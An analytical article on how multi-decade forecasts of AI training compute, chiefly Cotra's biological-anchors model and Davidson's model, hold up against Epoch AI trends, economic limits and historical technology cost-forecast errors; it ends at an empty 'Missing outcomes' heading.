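# Testing long-run forecasts of AI compute growth against economic models

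## How multi-decade compute forecasts are built

Compute forecasts project how much computation developers of artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to use at future dates. They matter to wider forecasts of AI because AI systems have become more capable as the computation used to train them has grown, and because computation is much easier to measure than capability. A forecaster who expects that link to hold can replace a hard question about what machines will do in 2045 with a question about chips, prices and budgets. Some compute forecasts look only a few years ahead, while others run to 2050 or 2100, well past any company's plans. The long ones can be checked against economics because the money to pay for the chips has to come out of an economy of finite size. Calling such a forecast too optimistic means only that it predicts too much compute too soon, not that more compute would be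 good or bad.

### Training compute, compute stock and the basic identity

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train one model, that is, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023), and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. "Frontier" training compute is the compute used in the largest training run at a given date.

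The compute stock is the total capacity of all AI chips installed at a given date, whatever they are used for. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. To convert other chips, it divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The compute stock can grow at a different rate from training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

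Nearly every long forecast of training compute starts from one identity:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × any gain from longer runs

FLOP per dollar, or price-performance, is how much computation one dollar buys. For instance, a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour delivers about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

Whether the last factor, run length, belongs in the identity depends on what "spending" means. If it means the cost of the chip-hours in a run, then doubling the run's length doubles spending, so the spending term already includes length. If it means the purchase price of the cluster, a longer run yields more FLOP for the same outlay (apart from electricity), so length needs its own factor. A forecaster who uses chip-hour costs and also includes a separate length factor counts the same growth twice. Otherwise the identity is true by definition,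 and any errors come from the paths the forecaster assumes for its factors.

### Why growth factors multiply

Because the identity is a product, the yearly growth factors of its terms multiply. If spending doubles in a year and price-performance improves 1.5 times, training compute triples. This growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large over a long horizon. Fifteen years of growth at 5 times a year gives 28 times as much compute as fifteen years at 4 times a year.

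Epoch AI split the recent growth in frontier models' training compute into three physical components. Using models released since 2018, it fitted separate exponential trends to the speed of the chips, the number of chips in a training run and the length of the run. Each year, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and run length by 1.53. Multiplied together, these make 3.65, somewhat less than the 4.17 that Epoch found by fitting a trend to training compute directly. The gap arises because some models in the database lack values for one or more components, so each trend rests on a different set of models. For models with all three values, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, and its difference from the direct trend was not statistically significant.

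Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they give a fair way to divide the growth among its causes. By that measure, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. The share of a chip's peak speed that developers achieve in practice may also have improved by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had an estimate of it, and Epoch left it out.

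Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate for decades. At 1.53 times a year, a three-month run would grow to more than 17 years within a decade. Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow the growth of training compute after 2027, unless developers compensate by using more chips. Without longer runs, the other two trends give growth of about 2.4 times a year, a much lower starting point for a long forecast than the headline rate.

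The same growth can be estimated from spending and performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs have been growing 3.5 times a year, and the performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the 5 times a year that Epoch finds for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. The periods do not match exactly, so this is a rough check that the figures are consistent.

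Other forecasters most often borrow the growth rate of "4 to 5 times a year" from a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, which recommended it as a baseline for future growth before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The range summarizes several fits, some of which depend on choices such as which models to include. For frontier models, which Epoch defined as those among the ten largest at their release, growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2 times a year. That fit excludes two versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose training used unusually large amounts of compute in simulated games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3 times a year.

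### Cotra's forecast

The multi-decade forecast that others have tested most often is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, published in 2020 while she was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She set out to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. One part of her model combines six rough hypotheses about how much compute that training would take into a probability distribution that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Two of the hypotheses are based on the computation a brain performs over a lifetime and the computation evolution performed. The rest of the model is the compute forecast, which estimates how many FLOP the best-funded developer could buy in each year up to 2100.

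*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays from Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, describes the structure of Cotra's compute forecast. Cotra multiplied FLOP per dollar by the amount a developer would spend on the final training run, and then by a factor for better algorithms. The last factor converts physical compute into effective compute, which accounts for needing fewer FLOP to reach the same result. Each factor follows a logistic curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off towards a ceiling. Without the ceilings, the cost of a training run would soon exceed the size of the economy. A run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 that grew 4 times a year would reach 4 × 10³⁵ by 2040, and at the price-performance Cotra forecast for that year it would cost about $17 quadrillion.

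Cotra's spending forecast began with a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. This was a bold number in 2020, when the most expensive run in a published paper had cost roughly $1 million and trained AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays a video game. Hadshar explains part of the gap in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra expected the most expensive run to be unreleased, and thought that such runs cost two to eight times more than published ones. Her conservative figure for 2025 was $300 million.

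In "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors", Ajeya Cotra assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025 to 2040. To get this rate, she estimated how much a company would pay for an entire project to build a transformative model and what fraction of that would go on compute for the final run. She then calculated how fast spending had to grow from $1 billion to reach that amount. After 2040, growth slows until spending reaches a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, then matches GDP growth of 3% a year.

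The 1% is an estimate of willingness to spend, the most that any developer will pay for the compute of one training run. Cotra based it on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each cost around 0.5% of American GDP for about four years. She thought transformative AI would be worth more, both economically and strategically, so she allowed up to 1% for up to five years.

Cotra assumed that the price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years, a rate between two historical trends. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey of earlier datasets that its publisher later updated, reports that computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every four years over the preceding 25 years, so prices halved every 1.2 years. In data from 2011 to 2017, a tenfold gain took 10 to 16 years, a halving time of three to five years. According to Hadshar, Cotra thought the recent, slower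 trend was more informative and probably a sign of diminishing returns. But the older trend had survived several changes of hardware, and it seemed wrong to her to extend the slower one over most of a century. She also cited the large improvement from Nvidia's V100 chip to the A100, and a one-off gain she expected from designing chips for deep learning. For the more distant future, she counted on technologies such as optical computing, three-dimensional circuits and reversible computing, or on something nobody had thought of yet.

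She also built the gain up from its parts for roughly the first twenty years. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the list:

- more efficient transistors, a factor of about 3
- chip designs specific to deep learning, such as lower numerical precision and faster links between chips, about 6
- chip makers spreading their research costs over more years once progress slows, about 2
- buyers likewise spreading the purchase price of a chip over a longer life, about 2
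- economies of scale together with further specialisation and optimisation, about 2

The listed gains multiply to 144 over twenty years. The trend, a halving time of 2.5 years, gives 256 over the same period, so the two figures are within a factor of two. Several of the gains arrive only if chip designs stop improving quickly. If performance stagnated, chips would therefore get cheaper, and price-performance could keep rising for a while.

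### The forecast worked through

Cotra released the model as a public spreadsheet. Others, including Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, have entered their own numbers into it, so a given set of inputs may not be hers. The example below uses a $1 billion run in 2025, a two-year doubling time for spending, a 2.5-year halving time for prices, and a ceiling of 1% of a GDP that grows 3% a year. These values match the published accounts of her forecast. The example also uses two values that are not in those accounts for the 2020 version: 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, and a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar.

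The starting value can be checked against a later one. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, and Hadshar lists three reasons. The A100 was two to three times more powerful than the V100, her original reference chip. Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental prices she had first used. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed, rather than the third she had assumed. Together these corrections multiply the figure by 6 to 13.5. Dividing the new figure by that factor gives 2.8 to 6.3 × 10¹⁷, a range that includes 4 × 10¹⁷.

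In 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2040, spending has doubled seven and a half times, to $181 billion, and prices have halved six times, which multiplies FLOP per dollar by 64, so the largest run uses about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The table continues this path, calculating the ceiling from a 2020 US GDP of $21 trillion and using constant growth rates instead of smooth logistic curves.

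| Year | Spending on the largest run (2020 dollars) | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | $440 billion (at the ceiling) | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 2050 | $510 billion (at the ceiling) | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² |

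Spending reaches the ceiling of about $400 billion around 2042. Until then, spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year and price-performance by 1.32, so training compute grows by about 1.9. Afterwards, spending grows by only 1.03 a year and training compute by about 1.4. Both rates for training compute are well below the recent 4 to 5 times a year, so Cotra's forecast contains a sharp slowdown from 2025 onwards and does not simply continue the trend. The ceiling on FLOP per dollar has little effect on the forecast before the 2070s. If price-performance has reached that ceiling by 2100, the largest training run that year uses about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

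After 2042, cheaper computation accounts for about nine-tenths of the forecast's remaining growth, measured in logarithms, compared with less than half before then. Cotra called her hardware prices the least robust numbers in the report and warned that they were particularly unreliable after 2040. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on hardware prices during the period when she considered them particularly unreliable. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, she had spent most of her time on the compute that transformative AI would require and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithms.

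Later accounts of Cotra's forecast differ on some inputs, and the differences are large enough to affect tests of it. With 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, every entry in the last column of the table rises almost tenfold. The path then reaches any given level about three and a half years earlier before spending hits its ceiling, and about seven years earlier afterwards, when growth is slower. Hadshar gives 2.5 years as Cotra's doubling time for spending from 2025 onwards, but also reports the two years that Cotra derived for 2025 to 2040. With 2.5 years throughout, the largest run of 2040 costs $64 billion instead of $181 billion, and spending does not reach the ceiling until about 2047. When Cotra revisited the forecast in 2022, she also thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was less likely than she had before.

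### Extrapolation in 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a simpler method. It multiplies three growth rates from the past decade: 1.5 times a year for compute per dollar, 2.5 times for investment in hardware and 3 times for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10 times a year as a conservative estimate of growth in effective compute. If the trends hold for another ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion.

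That calculation puts no limit on spending. Ten years of growth at 2.5 times a year multiplies investment by about 9,500, while cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 58, so most of the growth in physical compute depends on the assumed growth in investment. Genewein and colleagues stress the uncertainty in each rate and work out a second case for readers who doubt that investment can keep growing so fast. In that case, better hardware and algorithms alone still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least 4 each year. This estimate shows how cheap today's tasks might become, but not how large the largest training run would be.

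*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends trends in AI chip production and efficiency to 2050 to estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits the world's chips could run. Shiller extends current trends to 2030 with little doubt but calls the picture increasingly murky after that. He separately estimates demand from how many such systems people and firms are likely to want, but his supply estimate rests on the chip projection alone.

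### How fast compute is growing now

Each of these forecasts has to start from current growth, but published growth rates measure different things. The broadest measure covers new AI chips of all kinds. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, whose first sales had not yet appeared in Nvidia's accounts.

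This 2.5 includes the gain from cheaper hardware, unlike the 2.5 in the calculation by Genewein and colleagues, which is growth in dollars before that gain. On Epoch's figures, the dollars spent on new chips have grown only about 1.7 times a year (2.5 divided by 1.49). *From AGI to ASI* extrapolates growth in physical compute of 3.75 times a year. If Epoch's recent rate continued for ten years instead, the world would end up with about 58 times less physical compute.

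Compute spending is growing faster at the leading laboratories. Summaries in Epoch AI's *Publications* from November 2026 report that it is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI. These figures are company totals, not the cost of one training run, so they aren't directly comparable with the second column of the table above. They do show how a few firms can grow faster than the industry for a time by taking a larger share of the chips.

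The same reasoning applies to single training runs. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year, which cannot continue for decades. Either capacity has to grow faster or the run has to grow more slowly. Expanding capacity faster would be expensive. According to Epoch AI, capital expenditure (capex) on AI, which is firms' spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

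### What a test needs

A forecast built from this identity looks equally precise whether or not the paths behind it make sense. Testing it requires a second estimate of the same quantity, made in a different way. That estimate could come from a growth model (a set of equations that together determine an economy's output, saving and investment over time), from forecasters who have not seen the first forecast, or from a count of chips and power stations. In this field, cross-validation means comparing forecasts of the same quantity that rest on different data and assumptions.

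Converting both routes to the same quantity is harder than it seems. Hadshar compared Cotra's prices with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, but the tournament question was about a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers receive. Those discounts lower the price by a factor of two to three, so a gap of that size between the two forecasts need not reflect any disagreement about the future. Similarly, growth models yield total investment in a kind of capital, and the result can be compared with Cotra's path only after assuming what share of that investment goes to the largest training run. It also helps to compare spending and price-performance separately, because a forecast that is wrong about both can still get the total right. For example, a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP can come from $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar or from $100 million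 at ten times the price-performance.

The second route must also use information that the forecast did not, so Epoch AI's data cannot independently confirm an extrapolation whose growth rates come from the same data. Epoch's check of its own trend had this problem. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release date, which matches Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, but GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate the growth rate. A proper hindcast applies a method only to data available at the time and compares the result with what followed, so here the data must stop at GPT-3. When Epoch used only this earlier data, it found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range includes Epoch's estimate but spans almost a factor of ten after less than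 three years of extrapolation.

Finally, a forecast must be specific enough that some possible result would count against it. Shiller's two approaches both put the number of digital minds between millions and tens of billions, a range so wide that they could hardly have disagreed. The worked example is easier to test. It projects that the largest training run in 2030 will cost about $5.7 billion in 2020 dollars. A $100 billion run that year would show that the spending path was too low, while the path would prove too high if no developer had yet paid more than $1 billion for a run.

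## Scoring past forecasts against what happened

Epoch AI ran a single hindcast over less than three years, using a trend fitted to data that stopped at GPT-3. Extending a trend for 25 years requires many more trials than the short history of large AI models allows. Several researchers have used the longer records of other technologies to measure how quickly errors in cost forecasts grow. Their results bear mainly on price-performance. Spending and algorithms have no comparable record, so the best evidence for them is how accurate forecasts from 2020 and 2023 have been so far.

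### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost histories for 66 technologies, from transistors to milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the cost from which every later year starts.

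To make a forecast, they averaged the last m yearly changes and extended that average for τ years from the latest known cost. Part of the resulting error comes from future shocks, which add K²τ to its variance. The rest comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies that variance by τ². Together these give:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

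Suppose K is 0.2, the forecaster has 15 years of data and the horizon is 25 years. The bracket is 25 + 625/15, or about 66.7. Multiplying by 0.04 gives a variance of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 1.63. Since these are natural logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of e^1.63, or about 5, in either direction. Misjudged drift accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance. At a horizon of five years, the same forecaster's typical error is a factor of 1.7.

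A K of 0.2 is reasonable for Cotra's price forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also fluctuate more, and their two fits give a K of 0.20 or 0.23 for a technology whose cost halves every 2.5 years, the rate she assumed. At that rate, FLOP per dollar grows 1,024-fold between 2025 and 2050. With a K of 0.2, one standard deviation is a factor of about 5 in either direction, which gives a range from about 200 to 5,200. The records for individual types of hardware are noisier, with a K of 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. With those values, the factor of 5 becomes 7, 14 and 22.

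Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts from every possible past date, each based on the previous five yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could pool errors across technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size because shocks tend to persist, so a good year often follows another good year. They matched the data by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. With that correction, the typical error in the example rises from a factor of 5 to about 9.

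Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer histories, at least up to the 16 yearly changes they tried, which suggests that the drifts were fairly stable. However, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Few technologies had records long enough to test this, but the same error would make a long compute forecast too optimistic. The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the full records to exclude 13 technologies without significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to exclude.

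### Does time or production drive progress?

This method assumes a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall with time. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, ties costs to cumulative production instead, so each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the unit cost by the same percentage.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts of six such rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. Wright's law did best. Moore's law was nearly as accurate, though the gap widened slightly at long horizons. A rule based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. A rule combining Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied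 about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Wright's law and Moore's law did almost equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in nearly every case. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, and cost is proportional to production raised to the power −w, then cost falls at the constant rate wg, as Moore's law predicts. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) extended this result to noisy data and tested it on 51 products. They showed that Wright's law can do much better only if production growth fluctuates a lot, which it rarely did. Their forecasts with Wright's law also used the true future production figures, an advantage no real forecaster has.

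In Cotra's forecast, spending reaches its ceiling around 2042 and its growth drops from 41% a year to 3%, but prices keep halving every 2.5 years, as Moore's law implies. Under Wright's law, slower growth in production would slow the price decline, which would slow production growth further. If the whole chip industry's sales followed her spending path, a Wright's law exponent (w) of about 0.44 would match her prices before the ceiling, and prices after it would eventually halve only every 29 years. This is an extreme case, because the slowdown would take time to arrive and AI chips also benefit from what manufacturers learn by making other chips. Hindcasts on technologies with steadily growing production don't test which law holds when that growth slows, and most of Cotra's growth after 2042 depends on it.

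### The scorecard for Cotra and Davidson

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) asked why Cotra's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), centred on the 2050s, now looks too late to most people in the field. He compared measured trends with the growth rates behind her forecast and those behind Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which adds AI's own contribution to research and the economy. He took the measured trends from John Crox's 2025 re-run of Davidson's model, which replaced the original growth rates with Epoch AI's.

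The table below shows the comparison in yearly multiples. Cotra's figures are for her path from 2025, and Davidson's come from the original settings of his interactive model.

| Component | Cotra | Davidson | Epoch's trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | almost flat | 1.4 |
| Run length | not separate | not separate | 1.5 |
| Physical compute | 1.9 | about 1.9 | 3.6 |
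| Algorithms | 1.3 | about 1.25 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | about 2.5 | 10.7 |

Alexander reports the 3.6, 3.0 and 10.7 in the last column. The three entries above them are Epoch's growth rates for the number of chips in a run, chip speed and run length. Rounded to 1.7, 1.4 and 1.5, these rates multiply to 3.57. Multiplying that by 3.0 gives 10.71, which rounds to Alexander's total, so he very likely used these rates.

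If so, the first row of that column counts chips, not dollars. Alexander says both forecasters came close on spending but ignored run length. But Cotra forecast the cost of a run, which already includes its length. In the 2025 re-run, Crox cites growth in training costs of 2.6 times a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 for better hardware again gives 3.6, without a separate factor for length. On this reading, Cotra's path omits no factor, but its spending grows much more slowly than actual spending had been growing.

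The two accounts also disagree about the original forecasts. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, while the re-run puts Davidson's original forecast for growth in effective compute at about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying the components of each forecast gives a figure close to the lower one. Cotra's multiply to 2.4. Davidson's settings have world output growing 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips growing 19% and the share of chips used for training growing 55%. Together these multiply to 1.9, and better algorithms raise that to about 2.4, before a small gain from better hardware. Since 3.6 is also the growth of physical compute in Epoch's column, it was probably put in the wrong place by mistake. The accounts differ less on the measured trend, which is about 12 times a year in the re-run and 10.7 in the retrospective. The re-run's figure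 is higher because Crox started from Epoch's direct estimate of 4 to 5 times a year for physical compute instead of multiplying its components.

With the corrected total, algorithms account for somewhat over half of the gap between 2.4 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale, and physical compute accounts for the rest. Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithms and traces it to how Cotra estimated algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 to the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She argued that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a task that no system can yet do, and that such a task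 might need progress on several problems at once.

A 16-month halving time means efficiency improves about 1.7 times a year. Her adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 therefore accounts for only a third of the gap between her figure and Epoch's 3.0, and the rest comes from the paper's data. Alexander explains the remainder with later research, which found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and few ways remained to do it with less compute, while many remained for work at the frontier.

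The figure of 3.0 is much less certain than a count of chips. Researchers infer it from how models of different sizes and dates perform, and critics of Epoch's method think it fails to separate more efficient versions of existing models from gains that carry over to larger ones. Crox used 1.5 in the re-run's conservative scenario. If the true rate were that low, Cotra's 1.3 would be only slightly too low.

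### The level in 2025

The growth rates in Cotra's column apply from 2025 onwards, but Epoch measured its trends on earlier models, so the scorecard mostly compares her forecast for one period with the record of an earlier one. For the years that have passed, the level she projected for 2025 is a fairer test of her physical compute forecast.

Her inputs for that year, $1 billion of spending at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, imply a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach her figure from GPT-3 in 2020, compute would have to grow about 4.2 times a year, almost the same as the trend Epoch measured. In effect, she forecast the rapid growth of 2020 to 2025 and a slowdown after it.

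Cotra's forecast could have reached the right level only because two large errors cancelled out. The cost of Grok 4 depends on the price of chip time. At the example rate used earlier, $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run costs about $700 million and a dollar buys 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra's cost would then be 1.4 times too high and her FLOP per dollar 1.8 times too low. At $3 an hour, the run costs just over $1 billion and a dollar buys 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so both of her inputs are nearly right. The errors probably offset each other, but neither seems to have been large. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a comparison of forecasts, similarly calls Cotra's figure for the most expensive run by 2025 a bit too aggressive.

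Cotra's 2022 correction to her compute price makes the forecast less accurate if it is the only change. At her new figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a $1 billion run would have used 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Chip time would have to cost about 38 cents an hour to provide that much compute per dollar at the sustained speed in the example. Also in 2022, Cotra became less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025, which would have moved the result back towards what happened.

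By contrast, Cotra's rate for algorithmic progress applied from 2020. Over five years, her rate of 1.3 times a year multiplies efficiency by less than 4, compared with 243 at Epoch's rate of 3.0. If Epoch's rate is right, her effective compute for 2025 was too low by a factor of about 65, almost all of it from algorithms. That supports Alexander's main diagnosis for the period so far, even though his table understates how much slower her later growth in physical compute is.

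Davidson's model starts in 2022, so its growth rate for physical compute, 1.9 times a year, can already be compared with a few years of actual growth. If training runs had grown at that rate from the size of GPT-4 in March 2023, they would have reached a little under 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 used more than five times that.

### What moved the date

The purpose of the 2025 re-run was to find out when Davidson's model would now expect AI to be able to do all the tasks in the economy. The original settings gave about 2040. (Alexander quotes 2043, Davidson's median date for AGI.) Crox made two changes, and reported the effect of each one separately:

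| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox derived the lower requirement from assumptions about automation, not from any measured trend in compute. He assumed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that they had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. He combined these figures with Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. This gave a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, down from 10³⁶ in the original settings. Crox called this the more debatable of his two changes, and there is little direct evidence for the 2.5% figure.

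He then built three scenarios in which growth could change over time. In the central one, growth in physical compute slows from 4 times a year to 2.5 times a year by 2030, because the data centres would otherwise cost close to $1 trillion. Full automation arrives there in 2027 or 2028. It arrives by the end of 2026 in the aggressive scenario and in 2035 in the conservative one, and his average is 2030.

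Epoch's compute trends alone move the model's date by five or six years, to late 2034. The rest of the change depends on the judgement about how much research AI could already do. Alexander therefore overstates the effect of the trends by writing that the model gives 2030 once it has Epoch's numbers. Past forecasts also can't be scored against the 2030 date, because it isn't an outcome. Alexander notes that it fits current opinion, but current opinion is another forecast, and it is too early to tell whether the forecast of AGI in the 2050s is wrong.

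### What five good years can show about year 30

A forecast made in 2020 for 2050 has so far had about five years of testing, with 25 still to go. If a forecaster estimates a price trend from those five years alone, the random-walk formula with a K of 0.2 gives a typical error for 2050 of a factor of about 12, compared with 5 with 15 years of data. In the five-year case, five-sixths of the variance comes from not knowing the drift. These figures assume that the drift stays constant for 25 years. That assumption looks far less safe for spending than for hardware prices, and a hindcast on 53 technologies cannot show how long companies will keep increasing their budgets.

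Limits on growth are harder to test, because they don't affect the data until they bind. Cotra's path reaches 2 × 10³² FLOP in 2050. If training compute instead kept growing 4.2 times a year from the same level in 2025, it would reach about 10⁴². The two forecasts are identical for 2025, so her success in that year is no reason to prefer either one. Davidson's original settings also include a limit. Training can use at most 10% of all compute, so growth in physical compute falls to about 1.25 times a year after roughly 2029. Crox could replace the growth rates with observed ones, but he had no observed value for the limit.

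Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous early critic of Cotra, argued that her whole model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law continues. Alexander replied that AGI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails, so the assumption hardly mattered. This may be a good defence of her method for dating AGI, but it doesn't support a forecast of compute in 2050, which depends on hardware continuing to improve until then.

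A few more years of data could show whether the slowdown Cotra forecast after 2025 began on time, though not whether spending stops at 1% of GDP. The gap would be wide enough to detect. If training compute instead grows 4.2 times a year from 2025, runs would be five times larger than on her path by 2027 and nearly 60 times larger by 2030.

### Replies to the retrospective

Alexander judges Cotra's work favourably overall, as a sound method with one badly chosen input. Some critics think this is too lenient. They argue that her estimates of the compute needed for AGI had no reliable connection to reality, and that averaging several of them only hid the problem. Their main example is the evolutionary hypothesis, in which nematode worms account for most of the computation. Alexander defends the average, arguing that the highest and lowest hypotheses cancel out and that keeping only the most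 plausible one barely changes the result. The critics think that if a method produces absurd extremes, its middle estimates are suspect too. Their criticism applies to her estimates of the demand for compute, so a reader could accept all of it and still use her forecast of supply.

Another reply does affect the supply forecast. AI systems improved quickly after 2024 partly because developers let them use more computation while answering a question, known as test-time compute. Critics point out that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. They see this shift as the kind of change that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the forecast, had said would upset it. Alexander sees a kink in the trend that was too small to explain the error. One commenter partly defended Cotra,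 arguing that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people and so gives only a limited boost. If the critics are right, though, training compute has become a poorer guide to capability, and even a perfect forecast of it would be less useful than Cotra supposed.

Some critics also think Cotra should have kept her estimate of the date private, given how much its inputs could vary. Alexander thinks a forecast that needed only one or two corrections is an argument for forecasting, but he accepts that Cotra's analysis of uncertainty fell short, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. He cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had objected that the model used single fixed values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress. The numbers above support this objection, since the difference between algorithmic progress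 of 1.3 and 3.0 times a year grows to nine orders of magnitude over 25 years, far more than the random-walk error in prices.

### Missing outcomes

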